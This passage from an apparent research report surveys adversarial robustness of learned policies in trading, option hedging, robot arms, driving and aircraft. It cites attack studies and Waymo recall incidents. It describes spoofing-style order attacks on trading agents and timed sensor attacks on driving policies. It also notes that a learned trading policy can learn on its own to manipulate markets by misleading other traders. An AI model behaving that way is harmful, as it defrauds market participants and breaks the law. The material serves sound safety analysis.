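In 2024 Korkmaz named automated financial systems as a setting that already uses deep neural policies. Korkmaz made a similar remark about financial trading in a 2021 paper and supported it with a single source, a Financial Times article from July 2017 about LOXM, a trading robot at the bank JPMorgan. LOXM's task was much narrower than the phrase "automated financial systems" suggests.

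### Where firms use learned policies

LOXM carried out orders that clients had already decided to place. If a pension fund sells a large block of shares at once, it pushes the price down, but if it sells slowly, the price may fall for other reasons. Banks therefore split such orders into many small ones, a task called order execution. According to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), LOXM used deep reinforcement learning and drew on billions of past and simulated trades. J.P. Morgan reportedly extended it from Europe to the rest of the world at the end of 2017.

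A JPMorgan researcher, quoted in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock* (2018), said that LOXM placed only limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better. It chose each order's size and price and how long to leave it open. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues report in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (2018) that the bank was by then running a second generation of such a system. They restricted the actions it could take and built it from several smaller policies, partly so that staff could explain its behaviour to clients and regulators.

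The Royal Bank of Canada has run a similar platform since 2020. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the platform uses deep reinforcement learning to execute client orders and gained a second algorithm in 2022. The first algorithm takes over 200 inputs, according to the business publication Verdict. With that many inputs, the worst change to the inputs of a roughly linear network would have up to about 14 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

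Banks also use neural networks for hedging, which means holding assets whose gains offset possible losses elsewhere. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* that the bank was automating part of its hedging of simple index options. According to *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics*, the bank began testing a neural network on more complex options in October 2021 and expected to use it fully within months.

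The evidence is weaker for market making, in which a firm continuously offers both to buy and to sell. *Machine Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, examined four large firms that trade with their own money. It found that they mainly used supervised learning to predict prices, then changed or cancelled orders based on the predictions. A small change in the input could still trigger a different order, but such a network has learned to predict prices rather than a policy for choosing actions.

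The evidence on portfolio choice comes mostly from research. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024) reviews 167 publications, a sign of academic interest that doesn't measure how much money learned policies manage.

Surveys of financial firms count AI of every kind, so they don't show whether firms use learned policies. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 Dutch institutions used AI or planned to within a year, mainly for data analysis. Some proprietary traders also used it to optimise trading strategies, which could include learned policies.

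### Inputs that other traders can change

Anyone with a trading account can change what a trading policy observes, because its inputs usually include other people's orders. To alter a car's camera image, an attacker has to break into the car or tamper with the scene.

Suppose a policy has to buy 1,000 shares. It can pay $50.01 per share now, or bid $50.00 and wait for a seller. Prices tend to rise when buyers outnumber sellers, so the policy pays the higher price whenever buy orders make up more than 60% of the shares in orders at the best prices. With 5,000 shares on each side, buy orders make up 50% and the policy waits. If another trader then adds an order to buy 3,000 shares at the best bid, the share of buy orders rises to 8,000 out of 13,000, or 62%. This crosses the policy's decision boundary, so it buys immediately and pays $10 more than it would have if a seller had accepted its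 $50.00 bid.

If the new order is genuine, the price may well be about to rise, and paying the extra cent may be right. If the trader always meant to cancel the order, placing it is spoofing, a form of market manipulation that is illegal in the EU and the US. The order book looks the same in both cases. A policy that ignored every such order would be harder to fool but would lose useful information. A record of which traders often cancel their orders might help separate the two cases, if the policy's operator could get one.

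A certificate for tiny perturbations offers little protection here, because the extra order changed one input by 60% and a larger order would have changed it more. The attacker is limited by the cost of trading and the risk that someone accepts the false order, which would leave the attacker holding unwanted shares.

Markets also change without any attack. Price swings can become much larger within days, and a pattern that predicted rising prices can disappear once enough traders exploit it. Quotes for rarely traded options are often missing, so software has to fill the gaps with older values.

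Several firms may make the same mistake at once because they train their policies on the same price history or buy software from the same supplier. Separately trained trading policies may also share weaknesses, as the Atari policies did.

### An attack made of ordinary orders

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) tested whether a trader could damage a learned policy just by trading in the same market. They used a market simulator to attack three victims: a basic policy, a combination of three policies, and a policy from an industrial partner. The attacker, also a learned policy, could interfere only by placing orders and had the same starting budget as its victim.

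The attacker received the market state, the victim's inputs and each action the victim chose, and its training also used the victim's action probabilities. It did not know the victim's code, weights, network design or training method. A real attacker would have a harder task, because a rival would not normally have the victim's inputs or probabilities. Ataiefard and Hemmati argue that traders' actions are public on many platforms, but public orders usually don't carry a trader's name.

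They simulated 50 trading days for each victim in each of three market set-ups. The table gives the range across the set-ups.

| Victim | Returns lost by the victim | Budget lost by the attacker | Share of the victim's loss from direct trades with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Combination of three | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Industrial policy | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

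The victims' average reward per decision fell from 0.623 to −0.711. Less than half of the damage came from direct trades with the attacker. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attacker mainly altered the order book, which led the victims to trade badly with others.

The reward figures are hard to reconcile with the table. For the first two victims, the reward is the change in the value of their holdings, so a negative average should mean a loss over the day. Yet these victims kept 5% to 26% of their returns on average. Averaging percentages over days with very different returns may explain part of the discrepancy, but it is unclear how much.

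The attacker may also lose more money than the victim. Ataiefard and Hemmati describe the attacker as using less of its budget than the victim, but they compare a share of the victim's returns with a share of the attacker's capital. Suppose both start with $1 million and the victim would normally earn 2% in a day, or $20,000. If the attack wipes out 83% of those earnings, the victim loses $16,600, while an attacker that loses 16% of its budget loses $160,000. Such an attack would make sense only for someone who profits in another way, for instance from a separate bet on the price.

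The study also does not compare the attack with random orders placed on the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the attacker's strategy and how much any large, careless trader would have caused.

A learned policy can itself manipulate the market. If it earns more when its orders mislead other traders, training will reinforce that behaviour even if nobody intended it. The Dutch regulator AFM warned of this in 2023. In April 2026 it warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

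### How a neural network hedges an option

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. If the share price is above the strike on that date, the bank that sold the option has to pay the difference. To offset this risk, the bank holds some of the shares and adjusts the number as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network computes how many shares to hold.

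Let Sₜ be the share price at time t, hₜ the number of shares the bank holds until the next trading date, p₀ the price it received for the option, and P the final payment to the buyer. Its profit or loss is

PnL = p₀ + Σ hₜ (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − P

Suppose a bank sells a call option for $5 on a share that costs $100. The strike is also $100, and the price will move once, to either $110 or $90. If the bank holds half a share, it breaks even in both cases. When the price rises, the $5 premium and a $5 gain on the half share cover the $10 payout. When it falls, the premium covers the $5 loss on the half share, and the option pays nothing. If the network sets the holding at 0.6 shares instead, the bank gains $1 when the price rises and loses $1 when it falls.

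Because the holding is a continuous action, its stability depends on how steeply it responds to the network's inputs. A small error in the holding causes a small loss, equal to the error times the price move, but in a turbulent market many small errors can all cause losses.

Banks care most about their worst outcomes, so training often minimises the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, known as the conditional value at risk. The hedging loss for one price path is then

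loss = ω + max(−PnL − ω, 0) / q

where ω is a threshold that the training program adjusts along with the network's weights. With ten equally likely paths and q = 0.2, the conditional value at risk is the average of the two largest losses. If these are 6 and 4, it is 5. The formula gives the same answer at ω = 4, since only the largest loss exceeds the threshold, and 4 + (2/10)/0.2 = 5.

### What happens when prices differ from the training data

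In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) tested deep hedging networks in a simulated market where both the price and its variability change at random. They left the option's price p₀ out of the calculation, so a hedging loss of 1.93 means the bank would have to sell the option for 1.93 to break even on average across its worst cases.

Their attack shifts the simulated price paths. The distance d between an original path and its altered copy is the largest difference in price on any date. With N paths, the attack has to satisfy

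[ (1/N) Σ d(Sₙ, Ŝₙ)ᵖ ]^(1/p) ≤ ε

where Sₙ is an original path, Ŝₙ is its altered copy, and the power p is a fixed number above 1. Because the limit applies to an average over all the paths, the attack can concentrate on a few. With four paths, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, it can move every path by 0.1, or move one by 0.2 and leave the others alone.

The altered paths approximate the worst case within a Wasserstein ball, the set of price distributions reachable from the original by moving probability a distance of at most ε, averaged as in the formula.

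The table shows the loss of a network with standard training under the stronger of two attacks on the share price.

| ε | Hedging loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 137% |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 319% |

The loss rises gradually at first, whereas many Atari policies collapse suddenly. It then accelerates, and the loss per unit of ε is more than three times as large at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0.01.

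He et al. call the smaller disturbances modest because they barely change the statistics of the price paths. For example, when ε is below 0.1, the autocorrelation, which measures how a path's later prices relate to its earlier ones, changes by less than 0.005. A risk manager who checked only such statistics might not notice the disturbance.

Unlike an attack on the pixels of a game screen, this attack changes the actual prices and not just the network's readings of them. Even a perfect hedger might lose more in the altered market, so the network's errors may not explain all of the extra loss. They do explain some of it, because robust training reduces the loss. At ε = 0.5, a network trained against disturbances of 0.1 had a loss of 4.32, while a network with standard training had a loss of more than 7. On undisturbed paths, the robust network's loss was only about 3% higher than the standard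 network's.

### Robust training and real prices

To train a robust network, He and colleagues alternated between computing harmful changes to the price paths and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the loss on the changed paths. In some runs they also included the original paths in the training loss. This took about ten times as much computing as standard training. They then tested the networks on a million new paths from the undisturbed simulation. The brackets show the lowest and highest losses among networks trained on different sets of paths.

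| Training paths | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 (4.74–10.62) | 2.86 (2.74–3.60) |
| 10,000 | 3.00 (2.81–3.18) | 2.55 (2.52–2.61) |
| 20,000 | 2.20 (2.13–2.23) | 2.11 (2.09–2.13) |
| 50,000 | 1.977 (1.971–1.984) | 1.971 (1.967–1.974) |
| 100,000 | 1.950 | 1.947 |

With 5,000 paths, robust training cut the average loss by more than half and made the result depend much less on which paths the network received. With 100,000 paths, the advantage almost disappeared. Robust training seems to help here mainly by stopping the network from fitting the quirks of a small sample. In a simpler simulated market with constant variability, it made almost no difference even with 5,000 paths.

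A bank can simulate as many price paths as it likes, so it should rarely run short of simulated data, but its supply of real price history is limited. If each path covers 30 trading days, 5,000 separate paths would take about 600 years of prices for a single share. Banks therefore depend on simulators, and a network's performance when the simulator is wrong is the main concern.

He and colleagues fitted a simulator to the share prices of five large US companies over the year before 8 March 2020, trained networks on it, and tested them on real prices from the pandemic period that followed. In the first test, which used one price path per company, robust training lowered the loss for all five. Microsoft's fell from 4.34 to 0.56, with the starting share price scaled to 10. A result from a single path could easily be due to chance, so they also tested 300 windows of 30 days between March 2020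 and September 2021. In these windows, robust training lowered the hedging loss by 8% to 42%, depending on the company.

These windows overlap heavily. The period has only about 400 trading days, enough for 13 windows without overlap. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but it comes from a single market episode, because all five companies went through the same crash and recovery.

The benefit also depended on the simulator. When He and colleagues varied its settings across the range seen since 2008, adding robust training raised losses in the second test by 1% to 5% for all five companies. He and colleagues suggest that the older settings no longer matched the market. A bank would therefore need to test the simulator and the training method together, on periods not used for either.

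### Losses within one firm and across the market

One view is that none of this is safety-critical, because a firm can limit its losses with simple rules. Suppose a policy has to sell 100,000 shares priced at $50, and a separate program blocks any sale below $49. However badly the policy behaves, the shares it sells will bring in at most $100,000 less than they would have at $50. The program only has to check the price, which is easy.

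If a policy executes orders, stopping trading is a reasonable fallback, although it may leave the client with unsold shares. For a hedging policy, stopping can be dangerous. Suppose a bank has sold call options on a million shares and holds only half a million when it stops trading. Once the share price is well above the strike price, the bank loses about $500,000 for every dollar the price rises. A better fallback for hedging is to switch to a conventional hedging formula, with staff ready to take over.

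The opposing view is that limits on each firm do not protect everyone else. Suppose a 1% fall in prices makes policies at many firms sell, and their combined sales push prices down by a further b percent. If every further fall has the same proportional effect, the total fall is

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) percent

which is 2% for b = 0.5 and 10% for b = 0.9. At b = 1 or above, the selling doesn't stop until the firms reach their limits or the exchange halts trading. Every firm may stay within its own limits throughout, while pension funds and others who have to sell that day bear part of the cost.

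How likely trading policies are to sell at the same time depends on how similar they are. Retrained copies of the sepsis networks often disagreed about doses. Similar disagreement between trading policies would spread out their sales, while shared weaknesses would concentrate them. Even with stable decision boundaries, many policies could sell at once for the same sensible reason, as could conventional programs or people.

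In April 2026 the Bank of England included trading among the uses of AI that matter more for financial stability. A forum it runs with another UK regulator planned to publish a report later in the year covering AI-driven market contagion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). A committee of British MPs said the authorities' current approach exposes the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", as Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. These statements identify a risk but do not show that learned policies have already caused a market-wide fall.

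Existing EU rules cover some of the danger. AFM's *Algorithmic trading* explains that exchanges must test their systems under stressed conditions and have circuit breakers, which pause or restrict trading after unexpected price moves. Firms that trade by algorithm must assess their systems and controls every year and write a validation report. In 2026 the AFM told firms it expected them to have a concrete understanding of the risks of AI, and said it would request validation reports from some of them.

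The annual assessment applies to any trading algorithm, learned or not, so each firm must decide for itself whether to test with misleading orders or altered price paths. A pause in trading gives people time to step in, but a bank with unhedged options can't adjust its position until trading resumes. Because each firm assesses its own systems, even a thorough assessment may not reveal what happens when several firms' policies sell at once.

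## Robots, vehicles and aircraft

A robot arm, a car or an aircraft can injure someone within seconds of a wrong action, often before anyone can step in. Many of these machines also use cameras, which get bumped, dirty or exposed to glare, so they routinely face the kinds of natural change that made the Atari policies fail.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. Most of these policies therefore learn by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

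*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. It changed the tasks in seven ways: moving the camera, starting the arm in a different pose, rewording the instruction, changing the light, changing the background, degrading the image, and adding or moving objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed.

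| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
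| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

All five models completed more than 94% of the unchanged tasks, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. Moving the camera cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 59.7% and UniVLA's to 4.3%.

RIPT-VLA is similar to OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further with reinforcement learning. Its results are within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column. In this one comparison, reinforcement learning neither caused nor fixed the weakness, presumably because the extra training also used undisturbed tasks.

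The two most damaging changes are moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose. Moving the camera does not change the correct movement, so a policy that fails has responded to something it should have ignored. A different starting pose changes what the arm has to do, and a policy that fails this test lacks a skill that a more stable decision boundary would not provide.

Some of the models were also too stable. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. Tests that only reword instructions can't detect this problem, because a policy that ignores its instructions will pass them.

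These results do not show that tiny changes make robots dangerous. The changes are visible, and some are large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene. The tasks are simulated, and most of the models learned by imitation. A failed task can also be harmless, as when a robot misses a cup. Engineers can put separate limits on an arm's speed and force that work whatever the policy commands, although those limits would not stop the arm from tipping over a pan of hot oil.

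### Attempts to fix the camera problem

Training on more varied data made one robot policy much more tolerant of a moved camera but helped it less with new starting poses. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. On their final benchmark, the retrained policy completed 92.8% of the tasks with a moved camera, compared with 55.6% for a version trained only on the original tasks. With changed starting poses, it completed 30.3%, compared with 21.7% for the other version.

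Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, went a step further. They rendered the same moment of a task from two cameras and penalised the network whenever it proposed different movements for the two pictures. They also blacked out the wrist camera, so that the policy could not fall back on an undisturbed view. Success with moved cameras in simulation was:

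- 16.8% after training on the usual camera position only
- 79.8% after training on the paired pictures without the penalty
- 87.2% with the penalty

Most of the gain therefore came from the varied pictures. The penalty still helps, but it depends on correct pairing. When the experimenters paired pictures of different moments, success fell to 25.8%, because the penalty then pushed the network towards the same movement in situations that require different ones.

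They also tested a real robot on three tasks, from three camera positions not used in training. The penalty raised success from 48 of 90 attempts (53.3%) to 67 (74.4%), but the robot still failed to take a pair of headphones off a stand in 16 of 30 attempts. In a further simulation that left out some camera positions, the penalty made the policy worse at an unfamiliar camera height, so agreement between the training views does not guarantee agreement at other views.

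Another approach is to correct the camera image without changing the policy. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used a second network to redraw each image as the training camera would have captured it. In simulation, this raised the policy π0.5's average success rate with a moved scene camera from 69.9% to 94.5%. The method requires the camera's position, so it will make the wrong correction in the accident an operator would most want protection from, when someone bumps the camera and nobody measures its new position.

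Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, removed this requirement by having the policy estimate the camera's orientation itself. Most policies look at a picture from the camera's point of view but output movements relative to the robot's base. If the camera turns 15 degrees around the base and the policy doesn't notice, a 20 cm reach in the wrong direction misses by about 5 cm. Their network, CamVLA, instead predicts the movement as seen from the camera, Δp(camera), along with the rotation R between camera and base, and then computes

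Δp(base) = R · Δp(camera)

The table shows the average success of two existing policies, with and without this change, on five household tasks with a real robot arm. Each figure comes from 300 attempts.

| Policy | Camera in place | Moved 5° | Moved 10° | Moved 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
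| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helps at every angle, but part of its lead comes from better performance with the camera in place. At 15 degrees, π0 keeps about 25% of its original success rate without CamVLA and 37% with it. Even with CamVLA, the robot fails in seven of ten attempts at that angle and in about one of five with nothing disturbed, so sensitivity to the camera angle is not yet the main reason to keep these policies out of safety-critical work.

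Errors in a robot's movements may matter more than errors in the image it receives. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that noise added to the robot's movements did the most damage. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero. This noise is added after the policy has chosen its action, so it doesn't push the policy across a decision boundary, but it does show how little error the task tolerates. If a lasting error of 0.05 in the action makes half the attempts fail, and the action changes by 2 for each unit of change in the input, then an input error of 0.025 could have the same effect.

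Guo and colleagues blame imitation learning, in which small errors compound. They trained a policy against the worst errors in its own movements and against disturbed inputs. On a real robot under four kinds of disturbance, its success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's when both learned from 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher when both learned from 100. An existing method that only cleans up the images gave no measurable benefit against non-visual disturbances.

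### Well-timed disturbances in a left turn

A few bad readings at the wrong moment can also make a driving policy fail. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, simulated a left turn across traffic. The policy receives 26 numbers describing its own car and the six nearest vehicles, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. It makes at most 30 decisions per turn.

The attacker, itself a learned policy, may disturb at most five of them. It selects when to attack and a target acceleration for the car. A search using the driving policy's gradients then finds a disturbance, within a fixed limit on each number, that brings the acceleration the car chooses as close to the target as possible. The table shows how often the car crashed.

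| Driving policy | No attack | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard training | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| DARRL, trained against constant attacks | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| CARRL, trained against timed attacks | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

The PPO policy did not crash in undisturbed tests of 500 turns per training run, but it crashed in four out of five turns under the mildest attack. The highway-driving agents that Mohan and colleagues tested had seemed almost immune to perturbations, but those attacks treated each moment separately. This attack is timed for moments when an error is most dangerous, and crossing traffic leaves less room for error than highway driving.

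CARRL, Wei and colleagues' own defence, stores disturbed and undisturbed experience separately so that the rare disturbed moments make up half of each training batch. It also limits how far a disturbance may shift the policy's choice. It works well up to a limit of 0.05 and much less well at 0.07. It makes the car drive about 15% more slowly when nobody is attacking, which may be acceptable at a dangerous junction.

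An attack that can alter a sixth of all decisions is not very sparse. The disturbances may also be large. If the policy receives distances on a scale where 1 means 200 metres, the range within which it observes other cars, then a limit of 0.03 allows an error of 6 metres, which is longer than most cars. Some of the crashes would then come from false information that would mislead any driver, and a smoother policy would not prevent them.

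The attacker also needs access to those 26 numbers, which in a real car would come from software that interprets the sensors. Random errors of the same size should do much less damage, because with 26 inputs the worst combination of errors shifts the output of a roughly linear policy about five times as far as a typical random one. But an ordinary fault that lasts for several decisions, such as a van hiding an oncoming car, could resemble the attack quite closely.

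### Waymo's record on the road

The best evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had on similar streets.

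The figure for human drivers includes an upward correction for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction in serious injuries is larger, at 95%, but it is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less common, at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results varied by city, and in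 Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

This is strong evidence that the whole system reliably injures fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where it drives. It is much weaker evidence about any policy inside the system. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a disturbance to one sensor need not mislead the others. Remote staff can help when a car gets into difficulty.

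If a car's policy gives a dangerous command once every 10,000 miles and the other layers stop 99% of these commands, the car crashes once every million miles. A policy that gave such a command once every million miles, with nothing to stop it, would have the same crash rate. Crash figures measure the policy and the other layers together, so nobody can use them alone to determine how stable the policy is. A developer also cannot copy the policy into a cheaper car with one camera and expect the same safety.

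The comparison with human drivers has a similar problem. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to an ageing human-driven fleet mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. If they are right, much of the safety gain comes from something close to a run-time guard. The cars would be no less safe, but their record would be weaker evidence about learned driving.

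The miles were also driven with many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Miles driven with older versions are therefore only partial evidence about the current cars.

The record is also short by aviation standards. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even if there had been no serious crashes in that time, a tester could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 2 in 10 million hours. The airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 220 times stricter.

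### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and called the operation an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It reports no injuries or collisions from these incidents.

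Waymo had already tried to repair this fault. It restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, and the next day The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The human crash rates in Waymo's safety comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison could not have shown whether its cars were safe enough to drive on them.

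A separate recall filed on the same day concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it. A car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The officer's order still applied, so the switch from waiting to driving was harmful, and it happened without an attacker. Keeping the officer in memory for a few more seconds would have prevented the crash. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem in early November.

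Waymo's driverless cars were recalled in December 2025 after they stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus and should move out of the way. Better sensors would not have prevented these violations, because the sensors for detecting people were working normally. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

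It is unclear how far these errors came from learned networks rather than rules written by engineers. They resemble the weakness in KataGo more than the fragility of the Atari policies, because the system had an accurate enough view of an unusual situation but made the wrong decision, and at least one repair failed. A test that makes small changes to ordinary driving scenes would probably have missed all three faults.

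### Learned controllers in aircraft

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can often level its wings and climb, so a guard can use that maneuver as a fallback. US Air Force F-16 fighters carry an automatic system of this kind, which predicts the aircraft's path during a recovery and takes control if that path comes too close to the ground.

Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and can pull up with an acceleration of 40 m/s² at right angles to its path. It then follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40, or 1,000 metres, and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 134 metres, before it is level. If the controls take a second to respond, it loses another 100 metres first. A guard that takes over at 234 metres plus a safety margin prevents the crash, whatever the learned controller commands. The guard needs an accurate height reading and does not protect against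 hitting another aircraft.

The best-known flights of learned controllers used a similar arrangement. From December 2022, controllers trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2023, one of them flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the controller off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

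These flights show that a learned controller can handle a fast aircraft under supervision, but there were too few of them to show how often rare failures occur. DARPA counted 21 flights up to September 2023. Even if safety pilots did not step in on any of them, intervention could still be needed on up to 13% of flights. The engineers also kept changing the software between flights, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

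The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight. The agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance comes closer to addressing decision boundaries. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a trained model will operate, then verify that small input changes do not cause large output changes, and test under adverse conditions. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more independent automation for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

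A developer could meet much of the stability requirement with a proof if the network has only a few inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do. For a network that lands an aircraft by camera, the developer would have to rely mostly on testing, including in rain, in glare and on runways that look unlike any in the training data.
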